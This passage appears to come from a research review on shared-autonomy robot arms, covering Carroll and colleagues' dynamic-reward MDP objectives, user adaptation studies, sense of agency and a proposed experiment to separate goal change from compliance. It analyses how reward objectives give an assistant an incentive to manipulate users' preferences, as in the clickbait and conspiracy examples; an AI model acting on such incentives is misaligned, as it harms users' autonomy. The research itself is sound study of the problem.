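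*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), on chatbots that support patients in the EU, offers more practical guidance. It contrasts nudges with manipulation that would violate the EU's AI Act. Acceptable nudges are optional, explained, truthful and in proportion to the real benefits. They also serve the user's stated goals and don't play on fear or guilt. A chatbot may ask whether the user wants to do their hand exercises now or later, but may not tell them that their recovery will fail unless they start now. A warning light can meet these conditions. A pull that overpowers the user isn't optional, and even a gentle pull would need a screen or a voice to give the reason, since motion alone can't convey it.

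### A decision process in which the user's preferences change

Rules about methods leave open what the robot should be trying to achieve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of cognitive states the user might be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the user evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward a user in cognitive state θ would give a step.

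An ordinary MDP has a single reward function, which defines the best policy. In a DR-MDP, the same step can have a different score under each θ. If no policy is best under every θ, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to choose which θ will score each step. Tian and colleagues' planner includes the user's internal model in its state, so it can predict how the user will change, but that prediction doesn't determine which θ to use. Their planner avoids the choice by scoring everything with the robot's own version of the right answer.

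The tray task gives a small example, with invented scores. The left tray is A, the right tray is B, and we assume for now that both have room.

| | Object in tray A | Object in tray B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's score before pressure | 6 | 4 |
| User's score after pressure | 3 | 9 |

If the robot delivers the object to A without pressing the user, the user's preference doesn't change, so the result scores 6 by both the initial and the final preference. If the robot presses the user and then delivers to B, the result scores 9 by the final preference, which is 3 points higher, but 4 by the initial one, which is 2 points lower.

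Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Three of them differ only in which cognitive state scores the steps:

real-time reward = Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

final reward = Σ_t R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

initial reward = Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here θt is the user's cognitive state at step t, θ0 is the state at the start and θH is the state at the end. The table applies all eight to the trays, assuming that the user's preference would stay the same without the robot, that pressing takes one step and that only the delivery earns a score.

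| Objective | Preference that scores each step | Best policy in the example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The one held at that step | Press, then deliver to B | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The one held at the end | Press, then deliver to B | Ignores everything the user wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The one held at the start | Deliver to A | Holds users to a preference they may have good reason to drop |
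| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the robot | Deliver to A | Gives no credit for helping users improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one held at that step, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Deliver to A | May leave the robot almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The one held now, looking one step ahead | Deliver to A | Overlooks later harm, and still favours influence that pays at once |
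| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | The designer has to know which is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every preference the user could come to have | Deliver to A | Often permits only inaction |

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as the robot doing nothing under every preference the user could come to have. Among these policies, the objective selects one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning no other is better under one preference without being worse under another.

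### How the objectives go wrong

Suppose the user dislikes being pressed. The real-time objective counts this dislike, so pressing is worthwhile only if the dislike subtracts less than 3 points. The final-reward objective scores even the pressing by the user's final preference, so it ignores the earlier dislike if the user no longer minds being pressed.

The dislike also matters less if the robot will make many deliveries. Even if pressing loses 20 points, a permanent change that gains 3 points per delivery makes up for the loss by the seventh delivery. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for the real-time objective in a simple class of DR-MDPs with one irreversible change of preference. If the change leads to a higher average reward than the robot could otherwise achieve, influencing the user is optimal over a long enough period.

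Planning over a shorter period removes the incentive for influence that pays off slowly, but it can also leave later harm out of the plan. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends clickbait because it is rewarded for the click immediately, while the loss of trust comes after the planning period ends.

These calculations treat a 9 after pressure and a 6 before it as points on the same scale. If we halve the scores after pressure to 1.5 and 4.5, the user still prefers B by the same ratio, but pressuring the user no longer beats delivering to A. We couldn't tell which scale is right by observing which tray the user chooses.

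Using the initial preference avoids this comparison and makes pressing pointless in the tray example. But it doesn't always remove the incentive to influence the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximizes his initial preference motivates him to become a poet, and then keeps encouraging him after he comes to dislike the life.

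ParetoUD protects the user better but can stop the robot from helping. Suppose the user has a tremor and, steering alone, ends up at each tray half the time. Under the user's initial preference, the robot scores 5 on average for doing nothing and 6 for delivering to A. Under the preference they would have if the robot pressured them, it scores 6 for doing nothing and 3 for delivering to A. ParetoUD therefore forbids the robot from taking the user to A, the tray they want, because of a preference they would hold only if the robot had pressured them.

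Judging outcomes by the user's initial preference can even rule out the warning light. Suppose that A is full, and that a user who knew this would score A at 0 and B at 8. The initial preference, based on the mistaken belief that A has room, scores A at 6 and B at 4. By that preference, a robot that reveals the truth and then delivers to B lowers the score from 6 to 4. The constrained objective also rules out the light, unless the user would have noticed the full tray anyway. A designer could avoid both problems by modelling beliefs separately from preferences and scoring each outcome as the user would if their beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change of reward, but point out that current methods for learning rewards from people mix the two.

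Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective risks either unwanted influence or excessive caution. Their evidence is a set of small constructed examples in which the designer knows every preference the user might have and how the robot's actions would change it. These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often any of them would fail on a real arm. Carroll and colleagues also accept that a designer can easily pick a suitable objective for a simple setting. An arm that only fills trays is a simple setting, but a household robot with hundreds of tasks is not.

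In more varied settings, scores alone aren't enough to tell which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compare a system that can turn someone into a conspiracy theorist with an AI trainer that nudges a tired person to exercise. Both people object to the influence beforehand and want it afterwards. The two problems have the same scores and transitions, yet many people would accept the nudge and reject the conspiracy theories. Likewise, the user's scores for the trays could go from 6 and 4 to 3 and 9 because the robot kept pulling, or because the user noticed a crack in tray A. The robot can respond differently to these two cases only if it keeps track of what caused the change.

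### Initial, current or informed preferences

One position is that the robot should respect what the user wanted before it could influence them. This makes most sense when people have planned for a later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who asks an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders fast food. Similarly, a user who tires easily might ask the robot to keep to a slow, wide path whatever they do later.

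But holding users to an initial preference also means ignoring what they learn. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, argues that failing to follow legitimate changes will reduce users' trust. It suggests weighting old and new feedback differently when a change is legitimate, and using noise-tolerant methods when people are merely inconsistent. To choose between these, the designer has to know whether the user's preference has legitimately changed.

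Another position is that the robot should follow the user's current preference. *static vs dynamic alignment*, a forum paper, argues that AI should match what a person wants now, not what they wanted when it was trained. This suits shared autonomy, because the user is steering throughout and expects the arm to respond. But the robot may have produced the current preference itself. *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, a forum post, describes a person and an AI making dinner together. The AI's remarks about how healthy or popular a dish is could change what the person wants, perhaps to something easier to provide. A true remark about health may also be useful to the person, so a change in preference doesn't show that the AI did anything wrong.

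A third position is that the robot should follow the preference the user would endorse if informed. Philosophers have imagined an ideal observer for this purpose, whom Richard Brandt describes as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state, so a robot can't learn from the preferences people would have in it.

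The objection is weaker for a tray task, where being informed mainly means knowing which trays have room. Suppose both trays have room and pressure alone raised the user's score for B to 9. An informed user might go back to preferring A, or might find that they now like B. The robot can't calculate which will happen, but it can provide the facts, stop pulling and let the user choose. If it instead acted on its own estimate of what an informed user would want, it would be as hard to correct as Tian and colleagues' planner.

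A workable rule for a robot arm under shared control is to follow the user's current preference and tell the user any facts that bear on it. If the preference changed while the robot was pulling, the robot should not act on the new preference until the user confirms it when the robot is not pulling. Users could still make binding requests in advance if they had asked to do so themselves.

### If all assistance influences the user

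Critics of such limits can object that help always affects what people do, so a ban on all influence would rule out most assistance. Sagheb and colleagues call influence inevitable when people and robots interact, and point out that even the way a robot hands over an object can affect how the person grasps it. An arm that moves towards the trays also makes the user less likely to set the object down on the near edge of the table.

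One reply is to measure influence against a baseline without it. Carroll and colleagues compare how the user's cognitive state develops under the robot's policy π with how it would develop if the robot did nothing. Any difference counts as influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sets limits on the difference instead of forbidding it. If π₀ is the baseline policy, the divergence at step t is

D_t = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

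where d measures the distance between the expected preferences. One limit applies to the total over the whole period and another to the change per step. Since nobody can observe θ directly, the designer can compare what people choose in a fixed situation. If users choose tray B 30% of the time under the baseline and 50% after working with the robot, the divergence is 20 percentage points.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone who can't reach either tray without the arm. Plain joystick control would be better, because it lets the user act and leaves the choice to them. The limit on the total is also a problem, because a user who permanently moves from 30% to 50% adds 20 points to it every day. Even a modest shift will eventually exceed any fixed limit, including one caused by learning a true fact about the trays. *Constructive Alignment* is mainly concerned with large or rapid shifts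 that the system drives, especially ones that leave the person worse off. A designer would need to consider the cause of a shift as well as its size.

Sagheb and colleagues define influence more narrowly, as a change in the person's behaviour that increases the robot's reward. This definition covers the changes a robot has an incentive to produce, but it excludes harmful side effects that don't increase the robot's reward. It also applies whether or not the person benefits. In their driving study, for example, the autonomous car succeeded on the highway by slowing down people who earned points for progress. The experiments tested how to maintain influence but did not test a limit on it.

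Another response is to disclose the robot's influence, since users can more easily resist influence they know about. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested a basic form of disclosure. Twenty-five people used a robot arm to shelve groceries and sort recycling, with joystick control alone, with assistance but no feedback, and with the same assistance plus each of four kinds of feedback. The feedback indicated either only the object the robot predicted the user wanted or its confidence in several candidates, and was given either on a screen or through speech.

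Feedback brought the robot's inferred goal significantly closer to the user's actual goal and reduced corrective steering. Showing the robot's whole belief did not consistently improve agreement or trust. In the shelving task, 52% of participants liked the full visual display best, and 24% preferred a single box around the likely target. In the more cluttered sorting task, 16% chose the full display and 48% chose the single box.

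This is good evidence that a simple display helps users correct a mistaken robot. However, the researchers assigned the tasks, and the robot wasn't trying to change anyone's goal. The study also didn't test disclosure of planned influence, which would require the robot to tell the user that it was pulling to the right, and why.

In some experiments, people even scored higher when the robot withheld information. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, had 30 people share control of a simulated car online and 13 others stack blocks with a robot arm. One version of the robot revealed how capable it was through its actions, while the other hid this. In the block-stacking experiment, participants guessed the robot's ability correctly 75% of the time with the first version and 48% of the time, no better than chance, with the second. Yet people in both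 experiments scored higher with the version that hid its ability, and they did not clearly prefer either.

In the block task, the team gained points when both partners picked the same block. The secretive robot made the same choices whatever its ability, which probably made its next move easier to predict. It hid its ability but not what it was about to do, and it shared the person's objective, so the result doesn't support hiding a pull towards another tray. In simulations, secrecy was optimal more often when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly, but someone may use an assistive arm for years.

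Users may be unable to judge how much a system has influenced them, even with disclosure. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) recorded people's preferences before and after they interacted with software agents. Participants rated the manipulative agents much like a neutral one, so designers can't rely on complaints to reveal manipulation. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that informed consent is difficult to achieve with social robots, where people's responses to a robot matter as well as its abilities. A user who depends on a robotic arm to eat may also be unable to refuse its influence without giving up its help.

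A final argument is that influence is acceptable if the user can reverse it. A user who regrets putting an object in tray B can have the arm pick it up again, but they can't undo a cut or a spilled drink. A robot should therefore get clearer agreement before an irreversible step, particularly if the user's goal has just changed. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024), a thesis, considers irreversible actions and changing goals together.

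A reversible change in preference can still harm the user if the robot never stops causing it. In Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy example, the person returns to their original views as soon as the system stops influencing them. Under the real-time objective, the first exposure scores −100, each later exposure scores 100, and each step without influence scores 10. Over three steps, constant influence scores 100 and leaving the person alone scores 30, so a system maximising this objective would keep influencing them, and they would never get the chance to reconsider. For reversibility to protect its user, a shared arm would have to stop pulling from time to time.

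Users could also set some of these limits themselves. Someone might let the robot warn them and turn its gripper in advance, but forbid it to pull against them except to prevent a collision. They might later want to change this rule, but the robot should accept a new one only when it isn't pressing them to agree. People may welcome this arrangement, since Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, found that people felt largely in control of an autonomous household robot if they had programmed it themselves.

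## Testing whether users changed their goals or only their inputs

To enforce limits on influence, a designer has to tell when a robot has changed what a user wants. The user's steering is poor evidence of this, because people also steer differently when assistance changes how the arm responds. Suppose the user and the robot each have half the control, and the user wants the arm to move straight ahead while the robot pulls it to the right at half strength. To stay on course, the user has to push 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead. The standard belief update treats that push as evidence that the user wants the left tray, when the user is only cancelling the robot's pull.

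The update makes this mistake because it assumes people steer an assisted arm as they would an unassisted one. Aronson and Short call this the stationarity assumption and tested it in two experiments in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024).

### How people adapt to assistance

In the first experiment, 24 participants played a computer game, using the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into drifting bubbles. The ball could cross the window in about two-thirds of a second, which made it hard to control. Each participant played three one-minute rounds. In one, they had full control. In another, the ball followed the average of their command and a program's. In the third, the program had full control and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the player wanted.

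Participants popped more bubbles when they had more assistance. They also described different strategies after each round:

| Strategy described (out of 24 responses) | No assistance | Equal shares | Program in full control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A specific technique, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
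| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving as little input as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The recorded key presses fit these descriptions. Participants changed direction less when they shared control equally with the program than when they had no assistance, and less still when the program had full control. One participant tried to aim at first but then "devolved to mashing the arrow keys and it got everything". A belief update would still count those key presses as evidence that the participant was trying to reach a particular bubble.

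The players' overall aim in every round was to pop as many bubbles as possible, but their immediate targets may have changed. Eleven participants described aiming for clusters of bubbles when they shared control equally with the program, compared with seven when they had no assistance and none when the program had full control. The questionnaire had no question about which bubble a player wanted at a given moment, so some of the change in steering may reflect a change of target.

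For the second experiment, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway for a day and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups of candy. The analysis included results from thirty people. Participants steered the arm horizontally, then pressed a button to lower it, and the gripper closed at a fixed height. Those who picked up a cup kept the candy.

The assistance was wrong on purpose. It pulled the arm towards three points around the cups, and neither cup was among its goals. The cups lay inside the triangle formed by those points. Aronson and Short later used control theory to show that users can still bring an assisted arm to any position inside such a triangle.

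In the first four trials, the robot and the participant had equal shares of control. Participants picked up a cup in 42 of 120 trials, and successful trials took 29.9 seconds on average. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty for another four trials:

| Successes in the first set | Participants | Robot's share in the second set | Successes in the second set | Average time when successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
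| 0 or 1 | 16 | 20%, at half speed | 61 of 64 | 10.6 seconds |
| 2 | 9 | 50%, at the same speed | 16 of 36 | 14.9 seconds |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | 80%, at one and a half times the speed | 10 of 20 | 26.4 seconds |

Despite the robot's pull, all 30 participants reached a goal it didn't know about at least once in their eight trials, and 23 did so in the first four. Throughout, the belief update could assign probability only to the three points, and no participant wanted any of them.

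The evidence that participants learned how the assistance worked is weaker. On average, participants had 0.3 more successes in the second half of each set than in the first (p < 0.03). But the nine people who repeated the same difficulty succeeded in 18 of 36 trials the first time and 16 of 36 the second time. Participants could also succeed without understanding why the arm drifted, by pushing towards the cup whenever it drifted away. Some did work out more than that. Several looked for a position above the cup where the arm would stay still, and one moved the arm around first to see how it responded.

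Aronson and Short point out that both tasks were simple, so people may not adapt as well to harder ones. In the walkway, participants often watched others before their turn, and the easier level left almost no room for improvement. The researchers regard the second experiment as evidence that people can override conflicting assistance, not as a precise measure of how they adapt. That experiment had no unassisted condition, so it doesn't show how much harder the pull made the task.

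### When users can see what the robot has inferred

People also give different inputs when they know what the robot has inferred. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, gave participants a fixed goal, a green object among three. In half of the trials, a display showed the robot's estimate, as a percentage, that each object was the goal. Twenty-five online participants watched the start of a motion and chose whether to steer or let the robot continue. They let it continue significantly more often when they could see the percentages. Ten others steered a real arm and gave significantly less input with the display.

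Hoegerman and colleagues therefore changed the robot's model of the user. In the new model, a user who wants goal g tends to choose inputs a with a low cost:

C_g(x, a) = dist(x + a, g) − dist(x, g) + b(g) · ‖a‖

The first two terms give the change in distance to the goal. The last term is the user's effort, weighted by the robot's displayed belief in that goal. Without a display, the weight is 1. Users have little reason to keep pushing when they see that the robot already favours their goal, but they will make an effort to correct it when they see that it is wrong.

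In this model, a push against the displayed belief counts for more than a push that agrees with it. Suppose the trays are in opposite directions and the display shows 90% for the left one. With β = 1, a full push to the right changes the log-odds by 2.8 and a full push to the left changes them by 1.2. In the model without a display, both change them by 2. After ten pushes to the left, it takes four pushes to the right to make the right tray the likelier goal, compared with eleven in the model without a display. A robot that interprets inputs this way should therefore be easier to redirect, although the researchers didn't test a change of goal.

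Twelve people tested the new method on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching the salt or the pepper. They gave significantly less input with it than with the ordinary method and rated it higher. But the new method also increases the robot's share of control while the user gives no input, so the study doesn't show how much of the reduction in input came from better inference.

This arbitration rule treats a released joystick as agreement. But users also let go when they are tired, need to change control modes, or have given up on steering the arm where they want. In the last case, the robot would take more control from someone who still wants the other tray.

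### How much control users feel they have

Researchers can ask users directly whether they felt in control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, did this with 24 participants who used a joystick to grasp objects with a robot arm. They set the robot's share of control to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% without telling participants which. The share applied only to the direction of motion, and the arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick. Participants then rated four statements, including one that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will".

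Ratings on all four statements fell as the robot's share rose. Grasps with higher ratings also tended to have longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52), which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between performance and the sense of agency. The robot's share could explain this correlation, since a larger share both straightens the path and takes control away from the user. In some trials with a large robot share, the path was close to the shortest possible and the average rating was still above neutral, so the trade-off is not strict.

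Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate one part of this feeling during a task from the angle between the user's command and the arm's motion. In their data, larger angles went with lower ratings. But a designer who relied on this measure would miss users who had given in. When the user pushes left and the arm moves right, the angle is 180 degrees. If the user gives up and pushes right, the angle drops to zero, as it would if they had come to prefer the right tray.

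Asking users has limits too, because they can't report an influence they didn't notice. Participants did the grasps in pairs and said which grasp in each pair had more assistance. When the robot's share differed by 20 percentage points or more between the two grasps, correct answers outnumbered wrong ones. When it differed by 10 points, most participants thought the shares were equal.

In a second part of the study, participants set the robot's share of control themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 50% in 53.6% of the 192 trials, near 100% in 20.3%, and at zero in 4.7%. In two-thirds of the trials, participants never changed the setting during the grasp. The dial always started at 50%, and Collier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result. A test that has users choose between two trays could be biased in the same way if the arm started closer to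 one of them.

How much control people want also depends on what is at stake. Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34, who read descriptions of four household robots and rated on a five-point scale how much agency they would feel with each. The researchers' statistical model predicts these ratings:

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
| --- | --- |
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| The user programs it and it then acts alone | 2.5 |
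| The manufacturer programs it and it acts alone | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

Participants also ranked the robots for eight tasks, of which the researchers analysed six. Participants preferred one of the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they steered themselves first, and the fully autonomous one came last.

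These participants only imagined using the robots, and none of the four options was shared autonomy. Their answers still give a reason to doubt experiments in which little depends on the choice. People may go along with a robot over which cup of candy to pick up, yet insist on their own choice of medicine bottle. Most of the evidence also comes from people who don't need an assistive arm, and Collier and colleagues warn that users with disabilities may experience agency differently.

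### Influence that wears off

An experiment that measures influence only once can't show whether it lasts. In the driving study of *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), the autonomous car lost much of its influence within 12 encounters in each setting. Drivers in the laboratory got significantly further at the last encounter than at the first. The main test of this difference counted 10 people in three settings as 30 separate comparisons, which overstates the independent evidence, but the difference was also significant in each setting alone.

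The drone experiment in the same paper gave a less clear result. When the drone behaved predictably, 11 participants made it back away for longer in their last eight crossings than in their first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09, or about 0.18 in a two-sided test).

The researchers also used the driving data to build two simulated drivers, one trained on people's first four encounters on the highway and the other on their last four. Testing a robot against both is an easy way to check whether its influence also works on people with more experience.

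The influence that faded in these studies affected how people drove, while their goal stayed the same. They earned points for making progress in every encounter, and the laboratory drivers could always see their score. A change of goal might last longer or shorter than this influence did, depending on what caused it. A user who has seen that the left tray is full has no reason to go back to it, but one whom the robot has worn down may resist sooner next time.

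Later studies have run for longer, but they have not established how long a change of goal lasts. In the 2025 driving experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, each person had 180 encounters with the car almost without a break, so the experiment covered a long stretch of practice rather than months of daily use.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested what people could do after the assistance stopped. In two simulated driving tasks with 60 participants, its method improved unassisted skill up to seven times as much as ordinary blended assistance did. The paper leaves longer studies of retention to future work. The same kind of test would also suit goals, since the choices people make without the robot show which changes have lasted.

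Few studies have examined assistive robots in homes. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a longitudinal deployment in which people controlled a mobile robot through muscle signals, and notes that few manipulation systems have reached repeated use at home. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries made less effort with a fully autonomous arm but were more satisfied with manual control at the end.

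### A test that separates the explanations

To tell a changed goal from changed inputs, researchers need a record of the goal that doesn't depend on steering. Suppose they want to know whether a robot that pulls to the right changes which of two trays people want, when both trays have room. Before touching the joystick, each user privately chooses a tray on a screen the robot can't access and rates how much they care which tray it is. The choice should have a real consequence, such as which of two drinks they get. The researchers also ask what each user believes about the trays, so they can later identify users who switched because they learned something.

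Each user then steers several times to the tray they chose, with and without ordinary assistance. If the user's goal stays the same, any consistent difference in their inputs is adaptation to the controls. For example, one person might routinely push left to slow an arm that is moving right too fast. Without this baseline, the researchers could mistake that habit for a change of goal.

The next trials include changes of goal at known times. When the arm is partway to the tray, one tone tells some users to switch trays and another tells the rest to carry on. Everyone hears a tone, so the interruption alone can't explain a difference between the groups. The researchers vary its timing to keep users from anticipating it, and record three moments:

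- when the user's input first turns towards the new tray
- when the robot's belief first favours that tray
- when the arm starts moving towards it

The time from the tone to the first of these is the user's reaction time, which designers shouldn't blame on the robot. The time from the first to the last is the delay in redirecting the arm. The researchers also calculate how much extra input the assistance made necessary:

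extra input = Σ_t ‖u_H(t)‖ Δt with assistance − Σ_t ‖u_H(t)‖ Δt without assistance

Both sums cover the time from the user's first push towards the new tray until the arm starts moving towards it. If a user has to push at full strength for 2 seconds with assistance and 0.3 seconds without it, assistance adds 1.7 seconds of full-strength input to redirecting the robot.

These tests need a comparison without assistance because changing course is difficult in itself. Over ten sessions of the target-switching experiment in *Robot Trajectron V2*, a monkey reached the new target in 67.4% of trials with assistance and 79.7% with direct control. The assistance therefore accounts for about 12 percentage points of failures, and the other 20 or so would probably have happened anyway.

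To test the robot's influence, the researchers can then randomly assign half the users to a robot that pulls towards the tray they didn't choose, and the other half to one that gives ordinary assistance. Nobody tells either group to switch. The second group shows how many people change their minds without being pulled.

Afterwards, users report privately which tray they wanted by the end, and whether they changed their mind, gave in to the robot or were only correcting the arm. They then choose again with the assistance off and the arm starting midway between the trays. Users who can't control the arm with an unassisted joystick can name a tray instead. In the 51-person bottle experiment, participants chose a bottle beforehand but did not choose again without assistance.

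For a user who originally chose the left tray, the results would suggest the following:

| What happens during the pull | Goal reported afterwards | Choice without the robot | Likeliest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The object goes to the right tray | Right | Right | The goal changed |
| The object goes to the right tray | Left | Left | Compliance |
| The user steers differently, but the object goes to the left tray | Left | Left | Adaptation to the controls |
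| The object goes to the right tray | Right | Left | A temporary change, or an excuse for having given in |
| The object goes to the right tray | Left | Right | Habit, or no strong preference |

The last two patterns are ambiguous, but the user's rating of how much they cared may help explain them. A user who says both drinks are fine and then picks a different one each time probably hasn't changed their mind.

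Some people switch for their own reasons, so the strongest evidence comes from comparing users who felt the robot's pull with users who didn't. Suppose 50% of the first group and 10% of the second put the object in the tray they hadn't originally chosen. When they later choose without the robot, 30% of the first group and 10% of the second pick that tray. The pull changed where the object went for 40% of users, but it changed the later choice of only 20%. The other 20% probably complied without changing their goal.

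Researchers would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 10%. Most experiments on influence and assistance have had far fewer. Putting each person through both conditions would normally reduce the number of people needed, but here the first condition could affect the choices people make in the second.

Researchers should repeat the whole comparison after at least a dozen encounters, since that was enough for drivers to start getting past the autonomous car. They should repeat it once more after some days without pulling. If the share of users who choose the other tray on their own falls from 30% back to 10%, the change of goal was temporary. If that share stays the same but fewer objects go to the other tray while the robot pulls, users have learned to resist the robot.

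At the end, the researchers should tell users that the robot pulled on purpose and offer the choice again. A user who still picks the right tray has kept the new preference after learning how it was formed.
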